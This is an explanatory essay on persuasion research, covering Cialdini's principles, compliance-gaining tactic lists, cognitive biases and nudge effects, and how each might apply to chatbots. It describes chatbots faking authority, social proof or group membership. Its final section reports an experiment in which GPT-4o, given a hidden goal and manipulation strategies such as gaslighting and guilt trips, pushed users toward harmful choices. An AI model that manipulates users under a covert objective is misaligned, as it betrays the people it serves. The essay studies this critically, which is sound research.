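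Social proof largely overlaps with the band wagon device of 1937, although Cialdini doesn't treat it as a trick. He added unity as a seventh principle in *Pre-Suasion* (2016). Neuroscience Marketing's *What is Unity, Cialdini’s 7th Principle?* quotes him as writing that it had been "hiding beneath the surface of my data all along". ConversionXL explains that unity is meant to go deeper than surface similarity, but it is hard to distinguish from liking. Rhoads and Cialdini had earlier used the student fundraiser as an example of liking.

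Cialdini regards the principles as shortcuts that usually lead to a good decision, but people can follow a shortcut without checking whether it applies. In an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer, someone with five pages to copy asked to jump the queue for a photocopier. When the person gave no reason, 60% agreed. With the reason "because I'm in a rush", 94% agreed, and with "because I have to make some copies", which explains nothing, 93% did. Cialdini acknowledges that Langer also found many situations in which people do not respond so mechanically.

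### Favours and concessions

Dennis Regan ran the founding experiment on reciprocity in 1971. An accomplice called Joe gave some participants a bottle of cola and later asked everyone to buy raffle tickets. Those who got the drink bought significantly more, giving Joe an average return of 500% on its cost. Participants who liked Joe bought more tickets if they had received no drink, but liking him made no difference among those who had.

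Larger studies of postal surveys found similar results. Rhoads and Cialdini cite a 1993 meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of earlier ones, in which enclosing money with a questionnaire raised the response rate by an average of 19 percentage points. Promising a similar sum for a completed questionnaire had no effect. In one experiment, 52% of people replied when the envelope contained a $5 cheque, compared with 23% of those promised $50 and 21% of those offered nothing. If people were replying only for the money, the promise of $50 should have drawn more replies than the $5 cheque. Some may have doubted that the $50 would arrive, but most people who received the $5 cheque and didn't reply never cashed it, which suggests a sense of obligation.

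Concessions can create a similar obligation. In a 1975 experiment, Cialdini and colleagues asked people to take a group of juvenile delinquents to the zoo for a day, and 17% agreed. They first asked others to spend two hours a week as a counsellor for at least two years. Everyone refused, but 50% then agreed to the zoo trip. This door-in-the-face technique has held up well. In FORRT's database of replications, the entry *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance* lists one repeat, by Genschow and colleagues in 2021, and classes it as successful. It found similarly high rates of agreement 45 years later on another continent. People who had refused the large request also agreed more often than people who had first heard a small one, so being asked twice can't explain the effect.

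People in some countries feel more obliged to return a favour than people in others. Researchers asked Citibank employees in four countries why they would help a colleague. Americans thought about what the colleague had done for them lately, Spaniards about friendship, Germans about the bank's rules, and Chinese employees about ties to their own group.

### Small commitments

In 1966, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked homeowners to put an ugly road-safety billboard on their front lawns. According to *The Science of Persuasion*, from Cialdini's own company Influence at Work, about four times as many agreed if they had earlier put a small card about safe driving in their window. In a later study, Israeli researchers asked residents to sign a petition for a recreation centre for people with mental disabilities, then returned after two weeks to collect money for the same cause. Of those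 who had signed, 92% gave, compared with 53% of those the researchers hadn't visited before. Almost everyone asked to sign did so, so the signers weren't just an unusually generous minority.

This foot-in-the-door effect is less dependable than those figures suggest. Cialdini and two colleagues found it in 1995 only among people with a strong preference for consistency. *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?* lists other conditions, including how much each request demands, the delay between them, and whether people feel free to refuse the first one. It also notes that some studies, including one on blood donation, did not find that a first commitment led to a second.

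The usual explanation is also in doubt. Freedman and Fraser thought that agreeing to a small request makes people see themselves as helpful, which then makes them more likely to agree to a larger one. A 1995 study confirmed the change in self-image, but that change didn't account for whether people agreed to the larger request.

### The hotel towels

Researchers have tested social proof repeatedly in hotel bathrooms. Goldstein, Cialdini and Griskevicius compared two cards asking guests to reuse their towels. When the card appealed only to the environment, 35.1% did so. When it said that almost 75% of guests took part, 44.1% did. In a second experiment, the most effective card described guests who had stayed in the same room, and 49.3% of those who saw it reused their towels.

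*A Room with a Viewpoint Revisited* (Bohner and Schlüter, 2014) repeated the comparison at a German hotel, with 724 observations. The reuse rate was 81.9% with the cards about other guests and 83.7% with the environmental card. So many guests already reused their towels that the rate had little room to rise, but that can't explain why the same-room cards did worse than the cards about hotel guests in general (78.0% against 85.6%).

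Other researchers then pooled seven towel studies, most of which had found no significant effect. They reported a Bayes factor of about 37, meaning the combined results were about 37 times as likely if the cards worked as if they didn't. Carlsson and colleagues (2017) objected that the method treated guests from all seven studies as if they had taken part in one. Their own analysis gave a Bayes factor between 7 and 12 when they assumed the effect was the same in every study, but the evidence became inconclusive when they allowed for even small differences between studies.

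They put the average effect, by standard weighting, at a log odds ratio of 0.226. Applied to the 35.1% in the original experiment, this gives:

odds with the environmental card = 0.351 / 0.649 ≈ 0.541

odds with the card about other guests = 0.541 × e^0.226 ≈ 0.678

reuse rate = 0.678 / 1.678 ≈ 40.4%

The average gain in that hotel would therefore be about five percentage points, compared with the nine that Goldstein and colleagues found. A hotel chain might still find that worthwhile, but it is much smaller than the phrase "weapons of influence" in Cialdini's book suggests.

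### Scarcity, authority and liking

In the best-known scarcity experiment, published in 1975, Stephen Worchel and colleagues gave some people a jar of ten chocolate-chip cookies and others a jar of two. Those with two cookies rated them as more desirable and more valuable, though no better tasting. Ratings were highest when the researchers replaced a jar of ten with a jar of two and said other participants' demand was the reason. The experiment supports the scarcity principle, but participants only rated free cookies, which is a much smaller matter than spending money.

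A larger test came when Miami banned phosphate detergents. Residents there rated the detergents more highly than residents of Tampa did, where they were still legal, and even thought they poured more easily. The two cities may have differed in other ways, but it is hard to think of another reason for the belief about pouring.

For authority, Rhoads and Cialdini rely heavily on Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, in which 65% of participants followed a scientist's orders to give someone what they believed were dangerous electric shocks. In one variation, the scientist told them to stop while the victim insisted on continuing, and nobody gave another shock. Obeying orders in a laboratory is different from taking advice, and a 1996 study of mock jurors is closer to everyday persuasion. In that study, an expert witness's high standing made the testimony more convincing only when the jurors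 could hardly understand the language. When the language was plain, they could judge the evidence for themselves.

The evidence on liking includes a 1978 study in which men received comments from someone who needed a favour. They most liked the person who only praised them, even though they knew the flatterer had something to gain, and untrue praise worked as well as true praise. The study measured liking, which doesn't always lead to agreement, but other experiments measured behaviour. Donations more than doubled when fundraisers said they were students too, and nearly twice as many people returned a postal survey when the sender's name resembled their own.

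Many of these figures come from Rhoads and Cialdini's review, and Cialdini had a stake in the principles it defends. The general tendencies are well supported. But the most striking figures mostly come from single experiments, and the towel studies show how much an effect can shrink when other researchers repeat the experiment.

### Pointing out a principle or faking it

In *Influence*, Cialdini accepts honest use of the principles and reserves his anger for people who "falsify, counterfeit, or misrepresent" the evidence that shortcuts depend on. An advertiser who truthfully calls a toothpaste the best-selling brand gives shoppers useful information. An advertiser who hires actors to pose as satisfied customers is faking evidence, and so is a bartender who puts banknotes in an empty tip jar. Cialdini urges readers to boycott people who do this, because fake evidence makes everyone's shortcuts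 less reliable.

Cialdini later drew the line somewhat differently, saying that persuaders should ask whether the principle is already "inherent in the situation" or whether they would have to manufacture it (Medical Xpress, 2017). The two tests can give different answers. Cialdini's brother Richard, who resold used cars to pay for college, gave every interested buyer the same appointment time. When a rival arrived, the first buyer would rush to decide. Richard had falsified nothing, because the rivals were real and there was only one car, but he had manufactured the competition.

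The Hare Krishna movement's airport fundraising raises the same problem. Members gave travellers real flowers, refused to take them back and asked for a donation. Cialdini criticises this for creating obligations that "didn't exist naturally", a criticism that fits the later test better than the earlier one.

Both tests are more lenient than the definition of manipulation used by El-Sayed and colleagues, which covers exploiting mental shortcuts in ways likely to damage someone's decision-making. A chatbot that repeated a true sales figure to stop a hesitant user from thinking could meet that definition, even though the figure was neither fake nor manufactured. Cialdini's tests are easier to apply and would make good critical questions, but they don't cover everything that is wrong with manipulation.

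### What can a chatbot supply?

AI researchers have used Cialdini's list to study persuasion by language models. *Mind What You Ask For* (2025) uses the six original principles and argues that each can have a manipulative effect. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) looked for the principles in 28 chatbot replies about changing religion. It found commitment and consistency in 23 replies, authority in 17, social proof in 9 and liking in 7. None used reciprocity, scarcity or unity. In *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), models trying to persuade other models planned to use commitment 90.2% of the time and reciprocity 14% of the time.

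These counts show what models tend to write, and neither study measured the effect on human readers. The counts also include harmless advice. The study of faith guidance counts a suggestion to read a religion's texts or attend a service as an appeal to commitment, but both are sensible ways to learn more before deciding.

Commitment is probably the principle best suited to chatbots. Rhoads and Cialdini report that commitments are strongest when people make them freely, actively and in public. A user who types out a goal has made an active but private commitment, and a chatbot with memory can quote it back weeks later. In a 1996 study, students at Boston University kept commitments they had made to a computer almost as consistently as those they had made to a person.

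A chatbot can also easily supply liking, by praising its user in every reply and copying the user's style. In Anders (2015), *New Technologies Persuade in Old Ways*, Cialdini says that such copying improves the outcome of negotiations. But a chatbot has no home town, so it would be lying if it claimed to share the user's. Unity is harder still, because a chatbot that writes "we parents" is falsely claiming to belong to the group, though it can honestly remind users of the groups they belong to.

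Reciprocity might apply to chatbots even though their help requires no sacrifice, since the favours in the experiments were small too. Influence at Work describes a restaurant study in which one mint with the bill raised tips by about 3%. When the waiter left one mint, turned back and offered another "for you nice people", tips rose by 23%. If the personal touch matters more than the price of the gift, a chatbot could supply it. But people who have asked for help, or pay a subscription, may feel they are only getting what they are due. Door-in-the-face needs no gift, since a chatbot can propose a yearly plan and then retreat to a monthly one.

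It is hard to tell real authority from fake. A chatbot may know a great deal of medicine, but it has no medical licence, so any claim to be a doctor is false. The mock-juror study suggests a less obvious risk. A chatbot can make any answer more technical, and users who can't follow the explanation have little to judge it by except the chatbot's reputation.

Social proof has a similar problem. Someone who reads "most people in your position pick this" in a private chat can't see or count those people, though the company may have accurate figures on what its customers choose. The chatbot can also choose the comparison group to suit the user, such as first-time parents or people with the same illness.

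Scarcity fits chatbots least well, because the same software can serve many users at once and at any hour. Cialdini found a vacuum cleaner company that taught its trainees to say they were too busy to visit any family twice. That claim would be absurd coming from a chatbot. A chatbot could still truthfully warn a user that a flight has two seats left, and its operator could create real scarcity by limiting messages or setting a deadline for a discount.

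## What did researchers learn from listing the ways people get others to comply?

Cialdini drew his principles from professional persuaders. Other researchers studied what ordinary people say when they want a friend, a child or a colleague to do something, and called this subject compliance gaining. They produced dozens of lists of these tactics, then disagreed about what the lists were useful for.

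### Sixteen ways to get homework done

In *Compliance-Gaining Behavior* (1967), the sociologists Marwell and Schmitt set out to make a "preliminary list" of the wide range of things people do to win compliance. They started from theory, not from recorded conversations. Muir, Dewdney and colleagues note in *Social Influence across conversational contexts* (2025) that Marwell and Schmitt's framework was John French and Bertram Raven's account of the sources of social power, which include rewards, coercion and expertise.

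*An Empathy Model of Compliance-Gaining Message Selection* (Boster, 1977) reprints their definitions of 16 techniques. In the examples below, a father wants his son to study.

| Technique | What the speaker does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Promise | Offers a reward for complying | "Study more and I'll raise your allowance." |
| Threat | Announces a punishment for refusing | "If you don't study, I'll cut your allowance." |
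| Positive expertise | Says that complying naturally leads to good things | "Good grades will get you an exciting job." |
| Negative expertise | Says that refusing naturally leads to bad things | "Without good grades you won't get into college." |
| Liking | Puts the other person in a good mood first | He jokes with his son, then mentions homework |
| Pre-giving | Gives a reward, then asks | He buys his son a bicycle, then asks him to study |
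| Aversive stimulation | Keeps punishing until the other person complies | He bans television until his son studies |
| Debt | Calls in past favours | "After all I've done, you owe me this." |
| Moral appeal | Calls refusal immoral | "It's wrong to waste your talent." |
| Positive self-feeling | Says that complying will feel good | "You'll be proud of yourself." |
| Negative self-feeling | Says that refusing will feel bad | "You'll be ashamed of yourself." |
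| Positive altercasting | Says that a good person would comply | "A mature boy would get started." |
| Negative altercasting | Says that only a bad person would refuse | "Only a lazy boy would put this off." |
| Altruism | Asks for help out of need | "Please, do it for me." |
| Positive esteem | Says that others will think better of the person | "Your friends will admire you." |
| Negative esteem | Says that others will think worse of the person | "Your grandparents will be disappointed in you." |

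The entries for pre-giving and debt both rely on what Cialdini later called reciprocity, and promises and threats reappear in the 2024 map by El-Sayed and colleagues.

Marwell and Schmitt then asked 608 undergraduates whether they would use each technique in four situations, for a total of 64 messages. They used factor analysis, which groups items that the same people tend to rate high or low, and found five groups. A further analysis reduced these to two, positive and negative messages.

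Boster argued that they had misread this result. Factor analysis of such ratings shows how people differ, but it doesn't show whether two messages mean similar things. Five real factors would also imply at least 2^5 = 32 types of persuader, which Boster found implausible.

Boster's own model needs only one difference between people. Each message has an expected effect on the listener's feelings, A, and each persuader has an "ethical threshold", T. Persuaders can misjudge how a message will go down, so the model adds a random error, e. A persuader uses the message if:

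A + e > T

If the errors follow a standard bell curve, someone will use a message half the time when A equals T, about 84% of the time when A is one unit above T, and about 16% of the time when it is one unit below.

This single difference can lead factor analysis to sort the messages into several false groups. Nearly everyone is willing to use a pleasant message, so those ratings separate only the most scrupulous people from the rest. Only the least scrupulous will use a nasty one. Ratings of two pleasant messages therefore rise and fall together, as do ratings of two nasty ones, but ratings of a pleasant and a nasty message are only weakly related. Boster found that the model fitted the 1967 data and a later study that Boster had co-written. In the 1967 data, students were also willing to use harsher messages when persuading someone for that person's own good.

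### The trouble with checklists

Other researchers built lists from what people reported or wrote. Richard Wiseman and William Schenck-Hamlin argued in *A Multidimensional Scaling Validation of an Inductively-Derived Set of Compliance-Gaining Strategies* (1981) that a list made this way is more valid and reliable. David Kipnis and colleagues published a list of workplace tactics in 1980. David Buss and colleagues collected 82 acts of influence in close relationships and reduced them to 12 factors, but Muir and colleagues note that Buss's team didn't consider the result universal. In *Leader Influence Behavior from the Target's Perspective* (2011), Mullaney compared ways of grouping the tactics that leaders use on subordinates and settled on two factors.

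A bigger dispute was over how to use the lists. Most researchers gave people ready-made messages and asked how likely they would be to use each one. The alternative was to describe a situation and have people write what they would say. *Item Desirability Effects in Compliance-Gaining Research* (Burleson, Wilson and colleagues, 1988) reported seven studies of the ready-made method. How socially appropriate others considered a tactic accurately predicted how likely people said they were to use it. These likelihood ratings were also fairly unreliable. Messages that people wrote themselves were much less open to bias toward socially appropriate answers, and more sensitive to differences between people and situations.

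A student may reject a threat on a checklist because threats sound bad, then threaten a flatmate who hasn't paid the rent. Burleson and colleagues advised researchers to stop using the checklists. They had tested both Marwell and Schmitt's list and Wiseman and Schenck-Hamlin's, so building the second list from people's own words hadn't solved the problem. The same caution would apply to asking a chatbot which tactics it would use on a customer, since it may describe more polite tactics than the ones it uses.

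Boster's model and the seven studies describe nearly the same pattern. Boster took people's preference for pleasant messages as evidence of how they persuade, but Burleson and colleagues attributed it to how people fill in questionnaires. More ratings can't show which explanation is right, because both predict the same ratings.

Researchers also scored the checklists in different ways. In *Compliance-Gaining Message-Selection*, James Dillard asked whether it is most meaningful to analyse each item separately, sort the items into groups, or add them all into a single total. The total makes sense only if one underlying factor drives all the answers, as in Boster's model.

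Researchers still need a list when people write their own messages, because someone has to classify those messages. Sorensen (1989), in *The strategy selection‐construction controversy*, offered a coding scheme for teachers' messages.

### 820 strategies, or 64

Kathy Kellermann and Tim Cole reviewed dozens of these lists in 1994. According to Changing Minds, a website about persuasion, they found more than 820 strategies in the academic literature and reduced them to 64. They subtitled their paper "Taxonomic disorder and strategic confusion" because the categories overlapped and the lists shared no principle for separating strategies.

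One sentence can easily fit several categories on Marwell and Schmitt's list, because different features define them. A promise differs from positive expertise in who delivers the reward, and from pre-giving in when the reward arrives. Self-feeling is about the listener's emotions, and esteem is about other people's opinions. Boster gives the example of a father who says that his son's friends would be proud of him for doing well in maths. This is positive esteem, but it is also positive expertise because it describes a good consequence of complying.

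One proposed remedy was to classify a message's features instead of giving the whole message one label. A rater could ask whether the message mentions a consequence, whether that consequence is good or bad, and who would bring it about. A promise and a threat would then differ only in whether the consequence is good or bad. Wiseman and Schenck-Hamlin had already looked for properties that distinguish strategies. Classifying features handles overlap well, but someone still has to decide which combinations are objectionable.

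Another remedy was to start from what the speaker wants. In *Types of influence goals in personal relationships*, Dillard asked people to recall a time when they tried to influence someone close to them. Their goals fell into six groups: giving lifestyle advice, giving health advice, getting help, sharing an activity, changing someone's politics and changing the relationship. The type of goal was related to how people phrased their messages. People often have several goals at once, and Wilson, in *Coordinating compliance and face goals within persuasive messages*, studied how they seek compliance while trying to look good and to protect, or damage, the other person's image. Goals are harder to identify in chatbot transcripts, because a company's commercial aim may appear only in its instructions to the model.

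The best argument for keeping the lists is that people can use them. Boster reports that by 1977 researchers had applied Marwell and Schmitt's scheme to 11 new situations and had always found a suitable message for each of the 16 techniques. This shows that the scheme is good for writing messages. Sorting messages written by someone else is a harder test, and the overlaps between techniques matter much more in that task.

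### Asking strangers for charity

In *Persuasion for Good* (2019), computer scientists Wang, Shi and colleagues paired strangers online and asked one person in each pair to persuade the other to give part of their pay for the task to Save the Children. They collected 1,017 conversations and labelled 300 of them, sentence by sentence, with ten persuasion strategies.

Seven of the strategies are appeals: logic, emotion, credibility, personal stories, foot-in-the-door, donation information, and "self-modelling", in which persuaders say they will donate too. The other three are questions about the charity, the listener's views on donating, and the listener's experience. Someone who asks "Do you have kids?" is preparing an appeal, although the question contains no argument. The propaganda labels for news articles include no equivalent of these questions.

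The researchers based their categories on theories of persuasion and a reading of ten conversations. Four coders labelled those conversations separately, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. After they practised on five more conversations, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was above 0.70 for every category. They then divided the remaining conversations among themselves, so the agreement figure comes from a very small sample. The researchers had also given the persuaders tips and sample sentences for different strategies, which probably made the conversations easier to label than ordinary talk.

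Foot-in-the-door is hard to label sentence by sentence, because no single sentence can show that a persuader has moved from a small request to a larger one. One of Wang and colleagues' examples is a remark that even a small contribution is a lot, with no second request. Their classifier sometimes mistook the strategy for a logical appeal, as in a sentence about five cents helping to save children.

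In an analysis of 252 people, only donation information had a significant positive link to giving overall. This label covers practical details, such as how the researchers would deduct the money. The researchers suggest that clear instructions make donating easier, but also that people who already intended to give may have asked how to do it. In that case, the label would mark a result of successful persuasion rather than a cause of it.

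### One list for every conversation

Researchers are still publishing new lists. *Think Thrice Before You Speak* (2026), a paper on persuasive AI agents, divides strategies into socio-emotional, cognitive and interactive groups. *IMPACTeen* (2026), a dataset of influence attempts on teenagers, selects 20 techniques from an existing taxonomy.

Muir and colleagues tried to make a list for conversation in general. They screened 2,129 search results, drew on 34 articles and kept techniques that appeared in several settings, from negotiations to online grooming. Their list groups 42 techniques under seven strategies: rapport and liking, negotiating, pressure, social proof, and appeals to emotion, logic and authority. They cite Marwell and Schmitt among the sources for five of the seven.

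The researchers then asked 164 people in Britain to imagine someone pushing them to do something they were reluctant to do. Participants rated 40 of the techniques on a scale from 1 (persuasion) through 4 (manipulation) to 7 (coercion), and rated how harmful and how hidden each one was. Eighteen techniques fell mainly into a persuasion group and 12 into a single manipulative and coercive group. The other ten, including emotional pleas, promises of reward and references to social norms, could have been placed in either group.

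The seven headings were a poor guide to these judgements. Seeking sympathy is listed under pressure, but participants usually grouped it with persuasion. Making someone feel indebted is listed under negotiating, but they usually grouped it with manipulation and coercion. A chatbot developer who banned everything under pressure and allowed everything under negotiating would get both techniques wrong by the participants' standards.

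People also thought that friendliness and humour hid the speaker's intentions most and threats hid them least. This doesn't fit definitions that require manipulation to be covert. However, participants judged short descriptions, not real conversations, so their ratings may have the problem that Burleson and colleagues found with checklists, since a word like "intimidation" already implies that the technique is bad.

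### Longer lists, less agreement

Petrova, Sokol and State (2026), in *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, re-examined all 1,017 charity conversations using a much longer list of strategies. They started with 45, taken mainly from Cialdini and from Marwell and Schmitt. In a trial, some were hard to tell apart, such as moral appeals and appeals to values. They merged these, leaving 41 strategies in 11 categories.

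Three language models labelled the persuaders' 10,600 turns. Agreement (kappa) between pairs of models was 0.38 to 0.54 on the 41 strategies, 0.44 to 0.62 on the 11 categories, and 0.66 to 0.75 on whether a turn was persuasion at all. These figures suggest that the finest distinctions are the least dependable, though they don't prove that the broad categories are better, because merging labels always hides some disagreements. For example, one model found guilt induction in 104 conversations and the others in 35 and 36, and all three agreed on only 16. Akbulut and colleagues also include guilt among their eight cues.

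An expert approved 84 of 100 labels after seeing the model's choice, which is an easier test than labelling from scratch. Nobody has measured how well two people would agree when using all 41 strategies. The more detailed list also left little data on some strategies, with 19 appearing in fewer than 20 conversations.

A longer list is therefore not a better classification, and what a rater can recognise depends on how the researchers built the list. Researchers who start from theory include pairs of opposites, such as promise and threat, even for settings where one of them rarely occurs. In the charity conversations, threats, pressure, urgency and scarcity together made up 0.2% of turns. When researchers build a list by reading transcripts, they find categories that fit those transcripts, such as donation information, which would be little use for labelling a chatbot's medical advice.

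PUPPET's 17 tactics served as instructions to a chatbot, so their use was closer to writing messages than to sorting them. A model can follow an instruction to use peer pressure and still produce a sentence that one rater labels bandwagon and another labels a threat to status. Wang and colleagues' coders found such problems by labelling ten real conversations and arguing about the results, a test that takes little effort to run before finalizing the definitions.

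## Does a catalog of cognitive biases show where people can be exploited?

Compliance researchers listed things a speaker does, such as making a threat or calling in a favour. Several AI lists also include anchoring, defaults and loss framing, which come from research on errors of judgement. Psychologists usually found these errors by giving people problems to solve, often with nobody trying to persuade them. A catalog of biases therefore describes the listener, and it isn't obvious how useful it is to a persuader.

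### From three shortcuts to 175 biases

In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman argued that people estimate probabilities and quantities with a few heuristics, or mental shortcuts. People may judge how likely something is by how closely it resembles a typical case (representativeness) or by how easily examples come to mind (availability). They may also start from a number and adjust it, usually too little (anchoring). Tversky and Kahneman called these heuristics "quite useful" but found that each leads to predictable errors.

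In one experiment, the researchers told some people that a group consisted of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told others the reverse. With no further information, people correctly put the chance that a given member was an engineer at 70% or 30%. The participants then read about Dick, a well-liked, married man of 30, in a description that gave no clue to his job. Whichever mix they had been told, they now put the chance that he was an engineer at 50%.

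Other researchers named many more errors. In *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics*, Gigerenzer (2018) quotes a 1996 sentence by the economist John Conlisk that lists more than 20 of them, and also mentions "the 175 or so biases listed on Wikipedia". Behavioral Scientist's *There Is More to Behavioral Economics Than Biases and Fallacies* criticizes the lack of agreement on how wide or narrow a bias should be. When a finding doesn't quite fit an existing label, it is easiest to add another, so the total of 175 is a poor measure of how many weak spots people have.

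A finding enters the catalog because people's answers depart from some standard, usually logic or probability theory, whether or not the error is useful to anyone who wants to influence them. For example, most people think more English words begin with R than have R as their third letter, although the opposite is true. That mistake has no obvious use to a salesperson.

### Four effects in numbers

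The 2024 map by El-Sayed and colleagues includes four effects that a persuader clearly could use. One is anchoring, which Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated by spinning a wheel of fortune in front of people. They asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. The number was irrelevant, but the median estimate was 25% when the wheel showed 10 and 45% when it showed 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

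A decoy is an option that is worse than one rival in every respect, but better than the other in at least one. Suppose a company sells 20 GB of storage for $10 a month and 60 GB for $20, then adds a plan with 50 GB for $22. Nobody should want the new plan, because the 60 GB plan is larger and cheaper. But adding it makes the 60 GB plan look like a bargain, and may draw some buyers away from the $10 plan.

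Defaults affect people who don't change them. Suppose that out of 100 customers, 30 are determined to buy travel insurance, 30 are determined not to, and 40 leave the insurance checkbox as it is. If the box starts empty, 30 people buy insurance, and if it starts ticked, 70 do.

The standard example of loss framing is a 1981 problem by Tversky and Kahneman, which Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) reused in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*. A disease threatens to kill 600 people. Programme A will save 200. Programme B has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, so on average it also saves 200. People tend to choose A. But they tend to choose B when the same programmes are described in terms of deaths, with 400 people dying under A and a one-third chance that nobody dies under B.

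### The bias and the technique

Anchoring can happen without a persuader, because the bias is in the person's own thinking. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and gave others the same numbers in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order, while the correct answer is 40,320. The students had apparently anchored on their own first few multiplications.

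One technique can draw on several biases. "Was $200, now $120, until midnight" sets a high anchor, makes not buying feel like losing $80, and adds time pressure. Different techniques can also exploit the same bias. A crossed-out price, a high opening offer and a row of suggested donations that starts at $50 can all exploit anchoring.

A list for raters would therefore have to replace "anchoring" with something the persuader does, such as "quotes an irrelevant or inflated figure before asking the user for an amount".

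### How well do the effects hold up?

Klein and colleagues repeated 13 psychological effects with 6,344 people in 36 samples, about two thirds of them American. They measured each effect in Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. Anchoring was far larger than most of the other effects. On four questions, including ones about Chicago's population and Mount Everest's height, d ranged from 1.17 to 2.42, and the effect was statistically significant in every sample. If the estimates followed a bell curve, a d of 1.17 would mean that the average estimate from people given the high anchor was above about 88% of the estimates from people given the low one.

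But some of that shift was reasonable, because Klein and colleagues told people that the true figure was above the low anchor or below the high one. The wheel of fortune gave people no information about the true figure, so the shift it produced is better evidence of a mistake.

Other effects were weaker. The disease problem produced a d of 0.60, about half the original 1.13, and was significant in 86% of the samples. The sunk cost effect, in which people go to a football game in freezing weather because they have already paid for the ticket, had a d of 0.27 and was significant in only half of the samples. Two effects did not replicate. Seeing an American flag didn't make people more conservative, and seeing banknotes didn't make them more supportive of the social system. A catalog that gives each effect only a name and a short definition makes them all look equally well supported.

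These were answers to quiz questions and imaginary problems. Research on nudges usually measures what people choose or do, which is closer to what a persuader wants to influence. A nudge changes how a choice is presented while leaving every option open, and defaults are the best-known kind. In 2022, Mertens and colleagues combined more than 200 studies and found an average effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.43.

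Studies that find an effect are more likely to appear in journals, which inflates such averages. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data with a method that estimates how many unsuccessful results are missing. The average fell to 0.04, or to 0.11 when they used only the most precise result from each study. For nudges about money, it fell to zero. In *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) also disputed Mertens and colleagues' reading of the evidence.

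The title of Maier and colleagues' reply is somewhat stronger than their results. They estimated an effect of 0.12 for nudges that change the structure of a choice, such as defaults, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43, so the effect could still be useful. They also found signs that effects varied in every area except finance, so some nudges may work even if the average one doesn't. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* notes that researchers are still very unsure which ones do.

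A separate set of trials is less prone to this problem because the researchers had the full record, including the failures. According to *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research*, Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos collected 126 trials by two American nudge units, covering 23 million people. On average, the nudges raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in studies from academic journals. The smaller figure is probably a better estimate of how a fixed message affects a large population.

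A catalog of cognitive biases may be a poor guide to where a chatbot can exploit people, because it could overstate or understate the chatbot's influence. According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, the effect of a nudge depends on whether the person already wanted the nudged option, not on whether anyone discloses the nudge. Nudges may therefore work less well for a chatbot selling people something they don't want than for a healthy eating campaign. But a chatbot, unlike a letter from a nudge unit, can answer objections.

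### Sensible responses

Gigerenzer objects that many supposed biases aren't errors, and he calls the habit of seeing biases everywhere the "bias bias". For example, people think heads-heads-tails (HHT) is more likely to come up in a series of coin tosses than heads-heads-heads (HHH). Psychologists have called this a fallacy, because in exactly three tosses each sequence has a probability of 1/8. But four tosses have 16 outcomes, of which four contain HHT and only three contain HHH. Anyone who watches more than three tosses is therefore right to think HHT is more likely to come up.

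Gigerenzer makes a similar argument about framing. Two logically equivalent descriptions can carry different information because the speaker chose which one to use. A doctor who says that 90% of patients survive an operation may be hinting that it is a good idea, and a patient who takes the hint is making a reasonable inference.

A patient can sensibly read a speaker's wording as advice and still be misled by a speaker who chooses the wording to deceive, just as someone who sensibly trusts experts can be misled by a fake one. If Gigerenzer is right, the speaker is at fault, and training people to ignore frames would deprive them of useful information.

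He also argues that the biases seem to do little damage. He cites a 2016 review by Hal Arkes and colleagues, who looked for people whose inconsistent preferences had turned them into a "money pump". For example, someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 for each swap, would have the original item back after three swaps and be $3 poorer. In more than 100 studies of such preferences, the reviewers found no one who had been continually exploited in this way. They also found that another kind of inconsistency largely disappeared once people received financial feedback or others began to profit from it.

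Gigerenzer admits a lack of evidence that biases cause harm doesn't prove they are harmless. In most of the experiments, no opponent was trying to take people's money. Feedback also protects only people who get it, and someone who buys one unsuitable pension on a chatbot's advice may not find out for 20 years.

Gigerenzer also disputes the idea that biases are permanent. In one study, 160 gynaecologists were asked for the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer. When the information came as conditional probabilities, 21% got it right. After they learned to turn the figures into counts of people, such as "nine of the ten who have the disease test positive", 87% got it right. The counts are also a frame, but a chatbot that used them would help its users reason, so a rule against framing would have to distinguish them from frames chosen to mislead.

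### What happened when chatbots tried

*Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026) describes earlier work in which chatbot users showed the typical framing effects and loss aversion. The presence of these biases does not establish that a chatbot can exploit them.

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this with 233 people and three versions of GPT-4o. Each participant considered three imaginary situations, which were either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a friend. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, talked with the chatbot for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

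The neutral version was told to help the user. The second had a hidden goal of promoting one harmful option. The third had the same goal and a list of 11 psychological strategies, including flattery, urgency, guilt trips and gaslighting. The researchers drew the list from earlier work on manipulation, including a 1987 paper by David Buss and colleagues. The table shows the share of decisions that shifted to a harmful option.

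| Situation | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and strategies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purchases | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

These figures include people who switched from one harmful option to another, so not everyone counted gave up a good choice. The hidden goal still made a large difference, while the list of strategies made almost none. Sabour and colleagues conclude that hidden objectives alone are enough to influence people.

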